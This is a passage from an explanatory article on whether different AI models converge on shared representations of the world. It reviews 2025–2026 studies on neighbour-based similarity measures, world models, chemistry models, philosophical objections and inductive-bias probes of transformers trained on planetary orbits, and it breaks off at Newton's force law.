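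Koepke and colleagues also tested pairs of models of the same modality (two vision models or two language models) on the enlarged set, to check whether scores fall simply because small differences matter more in a crowded set. Those pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Scores between text and video and between text and audio fell in the same way, in smaller tests with up to 100,000 items.

The image–text score did stay stable when the number of neighbours, k, was always 1% of the set. At 15 million items, this means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours.

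Researchers disagree about whether this result shows "local" similarity. Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours out of 1,024 local, but Koepke and colleagues reply that ten is about 1% of the set, enough to pick out a broad category and little more. If 1,024 people were scattered over a country, the ten living nearest to any one of them might be spread over a whole county, whereas among 15 million people the nearest ten might live in the same street. On their view, the "local" similarity that survived correction and the "global" similarity that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

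Koepke and colleagues have the stronger argument about the word, since a claim about which items are near each other should still hold when there are more candidates. But their result does not overturn the permutation test, which checks only whether two arrangements are related at all. Even a score of 0.008 is far above the chance level for ten neighbours among 15 million. Vision and language models do have something in common, but it is too coarse to determine an item's closest neighbours.

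Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with captions of up to 500 words. In addition to CKA, which gives most weight to a few broad directions of variation, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the rank order of the distances between all pairs of items in the two models. Longer captions increased the similarity, but the gains stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, pairs of one vision model and one language model scored 83–92% as high as pairs of vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% as high on RSA.

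Within single classes, the image–text pairs reached 77–85% of the vision models' level in RSA, a higher share than on the whole set. This doesn't quite fit the idea that the models agree on the classes and disagree only about the order within them.

Koepke and colleagues also questioned the one-to-one pairing of images and captions, since many captions can describe one image and many images can fit one caption. They used data with 11 generated captions for each real image, and 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they added more captions per image or more images per caption, the neighbour score fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. This happens because twelve pictures of the same red bicycle, for example, fill up one another's neighbour lists, while the neighbours of their single caption are captions for other pictures. Koepke and colleagues treat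 the drop as a weakness of the score, not as evidence that the models differ.

### Do better models still become more alike?

In the original results, better language models were more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked this trend on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they rated the models on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models were less similar to DINOv2 than the trend among older models predicted. Extending that trend predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than using their average for every model would have. The trend partly continued when they rated the models on common sense or text prediction instead.

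The captions may be to blame. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of 1,024 images. They rated the language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is how closely the rating and the neighbour score were correlated:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
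| Long, detailed descriptions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same descriptions cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| Short, noisy Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Short machine-written captions (CC3M) | 0.26 |

The result for the machine-written captions could easily be due to chance. The shortened descriptions are the most informative case, because they show that a caption can be short if it is clean and says what is in the picture. On the detailed captions, the correlation was 0.73 for a test of science questions but was not significant for a test of mathematics, so a language model's similarity to a vision model is not a general measure of how good the language model is.

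Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models shared more than 0.3 of their neighbours on the better captions. The two halves of CLIP shared fewer, although CLIP is trained to bring images and captions together. Models of the same modality scored about 0.5. When Herbst and colleagues compared all layers on the Wikipedia images, the score peaked at 0.143 in the later layers, but never at the final one. About 100 dimensions of each embedding were enough to capture most of the score.

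Their main comparisons address the doubt about newer models but not the one about crowded sets, because they used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. The trend with capability that Koepke and colleagues found was also a trend in coarse similarity. It disappeared at a million items and returned when they let k, the number of neighbours, grow with the set.

### Structure and distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the debate has mixed up two questions. The neighbour score compares small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, while CKA compares the whole set and uses the numerical similarities. If only one of them still shows similarity after correction, the difference could come from the scale or from the use of distances.

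They separate the two with a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. Imagine connecting a thousand villages by road, using as little road as possible. The resulting network is a minimum spanning tree, which for n items has n − 1 links. You and colleagues build one tree from each model's embeddings and count the links that the trees share:

overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

Across the 204 pairings of vision and language models, this overlap rose with capability much as the neighbour score did, and all pairings remained significant after correction. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

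They then gave each shared link less weight the more the models disagreed about its length. A parameter τ (a different quantity from the threshold above) sets how strict this is:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the lengths of the link in the two models, after rescaling. If one model makes a link 10% longer than the other, its weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. The average scores, as a share of those that ignore distance, were:

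| Strictness | Neighbour score | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall in the score is inevitable, because the formula can only take weight away. It is more telling that the trend with capability also flattened as the test became stricter. Better models' embeddings seem to be more alike in which items they group together, but there is much less sign that they are more alike in the distances between items. This matters if someone wants to use distances in an embedding to measure physical distances, such as how far a robot's hand is from its goal.

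You et al. conclude that the convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. That may be true, but the minimum spanning tree is only a partly independent check, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree. The study also used the same 1,024 items, so the objection about crowded sets applies here too.

### Vectors that change the output

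In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) compare a different set of vectors. For each word, they find the direction inside a network in which a small change does most to make the network produce that word. They compute this direction from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes. They call these directions, taken together, the model's J-space.

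One study compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words, using a version of CKA that corrects for width. In the late layers, models from different families scored 0.78 on average, against 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. The vectors the models use at the output to score each word gave 0.64 by themselves, which means much of the agreement was present without the intermediate layers.

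If two sets of vectors have the same kernel, a rotation is enough to turn one into the other. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the vectors of some words, then used it to map the vectors of other words from one model to another. Steering the second model with a rotated vector changed its output in much the same way as steering it with its own vector. The rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map, which can also stretch the space. They also took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the internal image data of a model that answers questions about pictures. That model then identified a dog in a photograph as an elephant.

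That second model had learned from images and text together, which may be why the transfer worked so well. A stricter test used 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. The transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairings with language models, but the rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the increase went to related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly push the model towards dogs in general.

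These classifiers had no text, but they did learn from 1,000 categories that people had chosen and labelled. Vision models of the DINO type, which learn without labels, showed no such agreement in J-space. Their neighbour score was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 that networks with randomized layers reached. The agreement up to a rotation may therefore depend on training the models to produce human categories. (A theorem of October 2026 gives conditions under which models trained by joint-embedding prediction agree up to a rotation, but these language models and classifiers were not trained that way.)

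### A test on world models

Most of this work compares models of still images and text, which are not trained to predict the results of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied models that are trained to do this. They used DINO-WM, in which a fixed vision model turns each camera image into an embedding and a second network, the predictor, learns to predict the next embedding from earlier ones and the actions taken. They varied the vision model and kept the predictor's design the same. They used five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope.

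The researchers used the predictor that planned best, which was built on a small DINOv2 model, as a fixed reference and compared the other predictors' inner layers with it. Predictors built on two other vision models, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to it in most tasks over ten rounds of training. The similarity usually dropped at the start of training and then recovered, so it was not simply a copy of what the vision models already had in common. It did not keep rising steadily when training ran for up to 50 rounds.

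The predictor built on ResNet, an older kind of vision model with a different architecture, remained dissimilar to the others. It succeeded in 76% of the maze trials, while predictors using the three larger DINOv2 models, which were far more similar to the reference, succeeded in 72–74%. In this task, at least, a model could plan about as well without resembling the others.

Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to connect them. This technique, called model stitching, tests whether one model can use what another has computed. In the maze, the combined models succeeded in 72–90% of trials. In a harder task, getting past a wall, the combined DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded in 62% or 64% of trials, depending on which came first. With the MAE predictor first, the success rate was 2% or 0%, although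 the unstitched MAE predictor solved more than half of the trials. Its neighbour score with the reference had also risen in most tasks, so a rising score is a poor guide to whether two models' parts are interchangeable.

All the predictors for a task learned from the same simulator, so some similarity was to be expected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not prove the models have recovered objective physical laws.

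### How to run the comparison

Anyone who wants to know how alike two models are can avoid most of these problems with the following steps:

1. **Run a shuffled baseline.** Repeat the whole analysis with the items wrongly paired, including any search over layers, and report the threshold next to the score. If the items come in groups, such as frames from the same video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups, or the threshold will be unreliable. Another way to deal with the search is to choose the layers on one set of items and compute the score on a different set.

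2. **Find the same-modality ceiling.** Score two good vision models against each other on the same images, and two good language models on the same captions. An image–text score of 0.3 is more impressive if two vision models reach 0.5 than if they reach 0.9.

3. **Use several neighbourhood sizes.** One neighbour, ten neighbours and 1% of the set make a reasonable choice. If only the last gives a high score, the models share broad categories. To find out whether they also agree on distances, add a measure that uses them, such as RSA or a corrected CKA.

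4. **Use a dense set of items.** Keep the queries fixed and add more items until each query has close alternatives, removing near-duplicates first. The alternatives should differ in ways that matter for the intended use. For a kitchen robot, a thousand photographs of similar cups, full and empty, upright and tipped over, are a better test than a thousand photographs of unrelated objects.

5. **Include many-to-many pairs.** Collect several captions for each image and several images for each caption. Treat all versions of the same thing as one item when counting matches, and let the size of the neighbourhood vary with how crowded each region is. Otherwise the score can fall just because one side has more versions than the other.

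## Decide what agreement between models says about the world

Suppose two models' embeddings arrange the same items similarly, and the similarity holds up against a shuffled baseline and in a crowded set of items. The similarity may come from the world that both datasets record, or from the people who collected the data, who may have photographed and described that world in the same selective way.

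Huh and colleagues named their hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that outside objects cast on a wall. In their version, the prisoners are networks and the shadows are streams of data. Phillip Isola, the senior member of the team, explains the similarity of language and vision models in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) by saying that "they're both shadows of the same world". His explanation is convincing only to the extent that other explanations for the similarity can be ruled out.

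### Three pressures towards a common embedding

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should grow more alike as they improve.

The first is that networks now learn many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones can arrange photographs by redness and ignore everything else. If it also has to estimate size and spot bruises, redness alone is not enough. Each new task rules out some of the embeddings that worked for the earlier ones, so fewer embeddings work for a network that handles many tasks.

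Network capacity also affects agreement. If a training objective has a single best embedding, small networks may be unable to express it and will learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore to one another.

Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend to find simple fits to data, and that larger networks do so more strongly. That tendency would limit how much large networks differ, even though they can fit the same data in many ways.

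All three are reasons for networks to become alike. To conclude that they converge on reality, we must also assume that the embedding which is simple and good for many tasks is the one that describes the world. Huh and colleagues appeal to the idea that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. But the simplest fit to a collection of photographs may rely on a regularity in the photographs. If nearly every picture of a cow has grass in it, green is an easy way to detect cows, and a preference for simplicity would push every network towards using it. Huh and colleagues concede that systems built for one narrow purpose may use such shortcuts. They expect a wide range of tasks to remove them, but that would work here only if some of the tasks included cows away from grass, such as on beaches.

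### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The three pressures do not establish what the networks are converging on. Huh and colleagues derive an answer for one kind of network, the contrastive learner, which learns to distinguish pairs of observations that belong together from pairs that do not.

They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Two events co-occur if they fall within a set window of time. Write P(a) for the probability of event a, and P_co(a, b) for the probability that a pair drawn from nearby moments consists of a and b. The pointwise mutual information of the two events is

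PMI(a, b) = log [P_co(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If lightning and thunder each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.005, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 3.9. Independent events have a PMI of 0, and events that occur together less often than they would by chance have a negative PMI.

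The derivation then goes as follows:

1. The learner receives some pairs of observations from nearby moments and others drawn at random from the whole history. It has to judge which kind each pair is.
2. The best judgement depends on how much more common the pair is among nearby moments than among random ones. The logarithm of the odds is PMI(a, b) plus a constant.
3. The learner judges a pair by the inner product of its two embeddings. With enough data and successful training, ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ therefore approaches PMI(a, b) plus a constant. (This also needs the world to be smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the PMI table.)
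4. If each event produces exactly one observation, and each observation comes from exactly one event, the observations have the same probabilities as the events.
5. Photographs and sentences then have the same PMI table, so a network trained on either ends up with the same kernel, up to a constant.

The fourth step carries the result over from the data to the world, and real sensors seldom satisfy it. Take a kitchen in which a full kettle, an empty kettle and steam each have a probability of 0.1. The full kettle co-occurs with steam with a probability of 0.04, and the empty one with a probability of 0.005. A scale under the kettle can tell full from empty, but a camera records the same picture for both:

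| Sensor | Observation | PMI with steam |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Full kettle | log(0.04/0.01) = 1.39 |
| Scale | Empty kettle | log(0.005/0.01) = −0.69 |
| Camera | Kettle | log(0.045/0.02) = 0.81 |

Even perfect training would leave the two networks with different kernels, and the camera's would contain nothing about the water.

Huh and colleagues say that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in a better version of the hypothesis, two models would grow alike only up to a ceiling set by the information their inputs share and by the capacity of each model. The gains from longer captions fit this suggestion. But two models that reach such a ceiling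 agree about what both sensors detect, and someone may need a quantity that only one sensor detects.

Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the team's four members, thinks they are wrong. He points out in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas much of what we encounter in the world is hard to translate from one medium to another. He gives the example of art museums, which people still visit although they could read the catalogues at home.

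### A kernel with no direction of time

The derivation has a second gap, which would remain even if every sensor were perfect. P_co counts a pair in the same way whichever event came first. Consider one machine that steps through three states in the order A-B-C-A, over and over, and another that goes A-C-B-A. Count the pairs that are one step apart:

| | A-B-C-A | A-C-B-A |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A to B, B to C, C to A | A to C, C to B, B to A |
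| What follows A | Always B | Always C |
| Pairs, ignoring order | AB, BC and CA, equally often | AB, BC and CA, equally often |
| PMI of any two different states | log(1.5) = 0.41 | log(1.5) = 0.41 |

The 1.5 is 1/6 divided by 1/9. Each of the six ordered pairs of different states has probability 1/6. Each state occurs a third of the time, so if the states were independent, each pair would have probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

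The two machines have the same kernel but run in opposite directions, so someone who had only the kernel could predict what follows A no better than chance. Any process has the same kernel as its reversal, whatever the window, because running a recording backwards swaps the order of every pair and P_co adds up both orders. A film of a cup falling and smashing has the same table of co-occurring frames as the reversed film, in which the fragments leap off the floor and form a cup.

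This limit applies to the derivation, but trained networks can avoid it. If each observation is a short clip instead of a single frame, a clip of A turning into B differs from a clip of B turning into A. Language models learn to predict the next word, so their training also depends on order. Huh and colleagues call the PMI kernel "just one concrete candidate" for the point of convergence. The kernel itself falls short of a world model because it omits actions and which state came next.

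### A theorem for joint-embedding models

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) replaces the contrastive learner with joint-embedding models such as LeJEPA. In its setup, the world has a finite set of states, and modality m turns a state z into an observation gₘ(z), such as a photograph or a caption. Each network trains on pairs of observations that someone has declared related.

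If the conditions below hold, there is a single embedding h of the world's states such that every trained network fₘ satisfies

fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z)

where Qₘ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A network that has seen only photographs and a network that has seen only captions then differ by one rotation. The proof is short. Since different states always give different observations, gₘ merely relabels the states. The two networks are solving the same problem under different labels, so they have the same solutions.

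The conditions are strong:

- The world is finite, and no two states look the same in any modality.
- The training pairs relate the same states, with the same probabilities, in every modality.
- Each network reaches the best possible value of its loss on unlimited data.
- The best embedding is unique up to a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for one form of the loss, provided there is a clear gap in importance between the last direction of variation the embedding keeps and the first one it drops.
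- The loss compares the two embeddings directly. World models of this family instead predict one embedding from the other through a learned predictor, often with an action as a further input, and Balestriero and LeCun say that their analysis does not cover these.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that h lines up with any physical variable, because the networks only have to agree with one another. By contrast, the result on joint-embedding prediction discussed earlier recovers a world's true latent variables when they are Gaussian. The embedding again loses the direction of time, because the pairs are symmetric. For example, if we pair states one step apart in the three-state machines, the two-dimensional embedding puts A, B and C at the corners of the same equilateral triangle for both machines, so it doesn't show which way each one cycles.

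When the modalities' pairs differ, Balestriero and LeCun bound the damage. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings is at most

(2√2/δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are rescaled tables of how often each modality pairs any two states, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and δ is the size of the gap for the second table. The bound is zero when both modalities pair the same states equally often, and it is nearly useless when the gap is small. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound.

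### Who chose the pairs

The theorem is a reason to examine a network's training pairs rather than its size. Balestriero and LeCun tested the effect of training pairs using Flickr photographs with five captions each. They trained three text networks of the same design on the same captions and compared each with a separately trained image network, using the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. The network trained to pair different captions of the same photograph scored 0.062. The one trained to pair two damaged copies of a single caption scored 0.047, and the one trained to predict the next word scored 0.042, against a chance level of 0.01. Captions by different people have little in common except the scene, but two damaged copies of one caption also share its wording. The second network can therefore use part of its embedding to record writing style, which photographs don't contain.

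On the Wikipedia captions from the original study, a text network trained in the first way on the texts of 940 million web images scored 0.184 against DINOv2. The best language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with more than 600 times as many parameters. But a further run with a different setting scored only 0.121. The texts also weaken the claim that the text and vision networks are independent, because most were written by an automatic captioner that uses CLIP to process images, and CLIP was trained on images and text together.

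These results suggest that scale is an inefficient way to make models alike, and that much of their similarity comes from how people choose the training pairs. DINOv2, for example, learns from pairs of crops of one photograph. Balestriero and LeCun trained two image networks on video clips, one on crops of a single frame and the other on different frames of a clip. DINOv2 was more similar to the first (0.144) than to the second (0.132), even though different frames are closer to the theorem's ideal of two observations of one scene. If a retailer paired product photographs by the warehouse that stocked them, and paired product descriptions the same way, the image and text networks could agree closely on an embedding organized by warehouse.

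### Replies from philosophy

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that discussions of convergence tend to run together:

1. Embeddings from different modalities have a common structure.
2. The common structure is growing.
3. It represents the world accurately.
4. It is becoming more accurate.
5. It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

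They accept the first claim, reject the fifth and take no position on the rest. The first implies none of the others. Someone deciding whether to trust a model of a bridge or a kitchen needs evidence for the third claim, which similarity between embeddings does not provide.

Their best argument against the fifth claim is that embeddings also agree about things that don't exist, such as dragons. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in an English embedding, the Portuguese word has the corresponding neighbours in a Portuguese embedding, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. This agreement is as good as it is for many animals. They also cite John Locke's experiment with water. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Some words, such as "hot" and "cold",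 describe how things affect us, and agreement about them is not agreement about anything fundamental.

Models can agree about dragons, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a thing exists. This is less of a problem for the statistical version of the hypothesis, because books and paintings of dragons are real and so are the patterns in them. Huh and colleagues even allow that an "event" in their derivation may be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. Dragons don't refute the hypothesis under that reading, but it then implies little about physics. Huh and colleagues can't use this reading to answer the objection and also claim that models are recovering the physical world behind the observations.

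Ramidi and Scharp argue that the common structure comes from the world by way of human experience. People meet mountains, trails and tents together, so they write about them and photograph them together, and models of text and of images pick up the same pattern. Our instruments further limit what the data contain. Ordinary cameras record light of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres because that is what people can see, and audio equipment is designed for human hearing. All of the data also come from one planet, with its particular gravity, light and air. As a test, Ramidi and Scharp suggest building a simulated world with known underlying factors, generating images, sounds and text from it, and checking whether separately trained models recover those factors.

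*Reality and Practice*, an ICML 2026 paper, accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics, but denies that a Platonic conclusion follows from either. The measures compare relations between items, and the derivation ends in a co-occurrence statistic of whatever process generated the data. The paper's alternative comes from Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On its account, categories are useful compressions whose members, like games, are linked by family resemblance and need not all share any one feature. Human practice, under physical constraints, ties pictures to words. Since practice changes, the geometry on which models converge would reflect practice at one time. On this view, models trained only on records from 1950 should agree with one another about what lies near "telephone" and disagree with models trained on today's records.

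Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask what makes an internal state be about one thing rather than another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Suppose a state becomes active whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might stand for dogs, in which case its response to the horse is an error, or it might stand for "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. A similarity score can't be used to tell which reading is correct, because two networks that respond the same way to the same horses will score well on either.

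Landau and Keren look for the answer in a state's function. Suppose a camera on a cat flap has a state that unlocks the flap, and its makers or its training selected that state for letting the cat in. Unlocking the flap for a fox is then a mistake. They recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a state, and draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a system can acquire functions by learning from success and failure, without a history of evolution. Without an account of function, they say, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. That seems right for the kernel comparisons. Experiments that move a vector from one model to another and test how the output changes provide some of the evidence Landau and Keren ask for, but that output is still a model's answer, not its success in the world.

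The question also matters to AI safety. Some researchers hope that any sufficiently capable AI will arrive at the same concepts as people because the world divides up that way, an idea that John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis develops in one form. People could then use a single dictionary to interpret an AI's inner workings. Convergence among today's networks gives this hope limited support, because they learn from records that people made with human instruments, of things that interested people. Satellite images and medical scans widen the range of records, but people chose those measurements too. Physics also uses different concepts at different scales. For example, temperature applies to a gas but not to a single molecule in it. Data from more scales might therefore produce a patchwork of concepts instead of one shared set. Networks trained on human records may well have many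 human concepts, which would be useful, but it is unclear whether they would keep those concepts when working on things that people have never described.

### Shared data weaken the evidence

As Quanta Magazine explains, stronger models trained on the same data might become more alike only because they are better at picking up its quirks. Convergence between models trained on different data sets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and convergence between models trained on different types of data is better still.

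A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Two vision models both place wolves close to snow. Either the feature is real, and wolves do spend much of their time in snow, or it is an artefact, and photographers just like to picture them there. Let the prior probability that it is real be 0.5, and suppose the models agree with probability 0.9 if it is. Write q for the probability that they agree if it is an artefact. By Bayes' rule,

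P(real | agree) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q)

If the models learned from independent collections, they would seldom pick up the same artefact, so let q be 0.1. If they learned from the same collection, they usually would, so let q be 0.8. The table also gives the result when the models disagree:

| Data | q | Probability of "real" if they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
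| Shared | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

When models share training data, agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to only 0.53. Training more models on the same pictures does not help much. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so even ten independent agreements would raise the probability to only 0.76. These agreements would not be independent, because the same misleading pictures could produce them all.

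The last column is relevant to a disagreement between Isola and Efros. Isola finds cases where models converge more compelling than cases where they may not, since "the endeavor of science is to find the universals". Efros thinks the differences are more revealing. In this example, at least, Efros is right when the models share data, because a disagreement moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.33, several times as far as an agreement does.

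Estimating q is the hard part in practice. People who post photographs of wolves in snow also write captions about wolves in snow, so a vision model and a language model can learn the same association from different types of data. If that raised q to 0.4, agreement between the two models would give a probability of 0.69. Habits that researchers share also raise q. Huh and colleagues mention that designers often aim for systems that reason as people do, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Either could make networks similar regardless of what the world was like.

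### Agreement between models of matter

Chemistry is a good field for testing whether models agree because they have captured something real, since the same physics governs every molecule and researchers can score each model's predictions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, others take the 3D positions of its atoms, and a few are general language models.

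The Platonic hypothesis would predict much of what Edamadaka and colleagues found. On a neighbour-based measure of similarity, models that read small molecules as strings and models that read their atomic positions scored higher than the best pairs of vision and language models in the original study. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate model. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

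They then compared materials from a collection called OMat24 with molecules from OMol25, many of them large and complex. Most of these models had been trained on the first kind of input but not the second.

On the familiar materials, the weak models went wrong in different ways. Training data affected how similar models were more than their design did. eSEN models trained on OMat24 resembled EqV2 models, which have a different design but were trained on the same data, more than they resembled eSEN models trained on other data. One would expect this if shared data were responsible for much of the agreement.

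On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted poorly, yet their embeddings contained almost the same information. The embeddings now grouped by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that they had collapsed into forms typical of each design, which lacked features needed to describe such molecules. Similarity measured across the whole set was higher for these molecules than for the familiar materials, although similarity among near neighbours was lower. Someone who used only a whole-set measure and didn't check the predictions could therefore have mistaken a shared failure for convergence on the truth.

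By contrast, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, even though its embedding was unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that this embedding suits only a narrow range of chemistry, and a model from the main group did beat MACE-OFF on a more varied benchmark. But MACE-OFF had also trained on small molecules, while most of the others had trained on materials, so the difference in training data may be enough to explain why its embedding differed.

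Edamadaka and colleagues therefore call a model general only if it is both accurate and similar to other accurate models, and they judge that current materials models fall short. Later work has found more similarity between models. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven leading models of the forces between atoms organize atomic environments in very similar ways and preserve trends from the periodic table, despite differences in design and data.

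Even the accuracy reported in the 59-model study needs careful interpretation, because it was measured against calculated energies rather than laboratory measurements. The calculations used density functional theory, an approximate method of calculating how electrons behave, and most of the models of materials had trained on energies from closely related versions of it. If the approximation gets a certain kind of bond wrong, models trained on it can all get that bond wrong in the same way, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the error.

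## Test whether a model has learned the physical law

An error that all the models share is hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. A tester who knows the law can avoid this problem by simulating data from it, training a network on the data, and checking whether the network has learned the law or only the patterns that the law produces. Planetary motion suits this test because astronomers found the pattern before they found the law. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler showed that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains tides and falling apples.

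### Accurate orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a network the kind of data Kepler had, observations of planets moving around a star. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They ignored the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart.

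Their network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned to predict each position from the earlier ones. Transformers usually work with a fixed vocabulary of symbols, called tokens, so the researchers divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

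The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. But this accuracy does not show whether the network had learned Kepler's ellipses, Newton's force law or something else, because any of them could give the same next position.

### How an inductive-bias probe works

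A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some answers over others when the examples allow several. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16 or with 14, and the choice is a clue to the rule they have in mind. In an inductive-bias probe, researchers give a trained network a small new task and examine which answers it chooses where the examples allow more than one.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the simplest case to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads, calling out "right", "left" or "stay". A network trained on the calls learns to predict the next one. To find out whether it generalizes according to which pad the frog is on, a tester can do the following:

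1. Label each pad 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
2. Train a copy of the network further on 100 sequences of calls, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up.
3. Record the labels that this copy gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network, 100 times in all.

If the frog starts on the leftmost pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second pad. A network that generalizes by pad should give the two sequences the same label in every round, even when the label is a guess. Write m(x) for the label that the network gives to sequence x after the extra training. The two scores are

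respecting state = Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state]

distinguishing state = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in different states]

The tester needs both scores because a network that always answers 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

They also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8×8 board. The state is the arrangement of tiles, but the networks received only lists of moves. Each cell in the table gives two scores, the first for a network that started the new task from scratch and the second for one that had already learned to predict moves. An LSTM is an older network design that updates a running memory at each step.

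| Task and network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Five pads, transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| Five pads, LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

Scores were high with two or three pads and fell as the researchers added more. In Othello, the transformer's predicted moves were nearly always legal, but learning to predict moves made it no better at respecting the board and worse at distinguishing boards. It tended to give the same answer for different boards that allow the same next moves. Its distinguishing score was 0.46 for those boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

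The earlier training still helped. After further training to judge which colour had more tiles, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained on the task from scratch. A network can therefore score low on this probe and still hold a good deal of information about the state.

For orbits, the state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state, and compared the network with an oracle, a model given the true state as input. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

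A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, for much the same reason that a block's mass does not affect how far it slides. The network therefore could not have learned the mass from the positions, which arguably made the test unfair. In a variation that largely avoids this problem, the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their motions. They gave it two labelled points from each orbit before testing it on the rest, and it still did poorly.

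### Training the network on forces

Vafa and colleagues then asked for the quantity at the centre of Newton's theory. The force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

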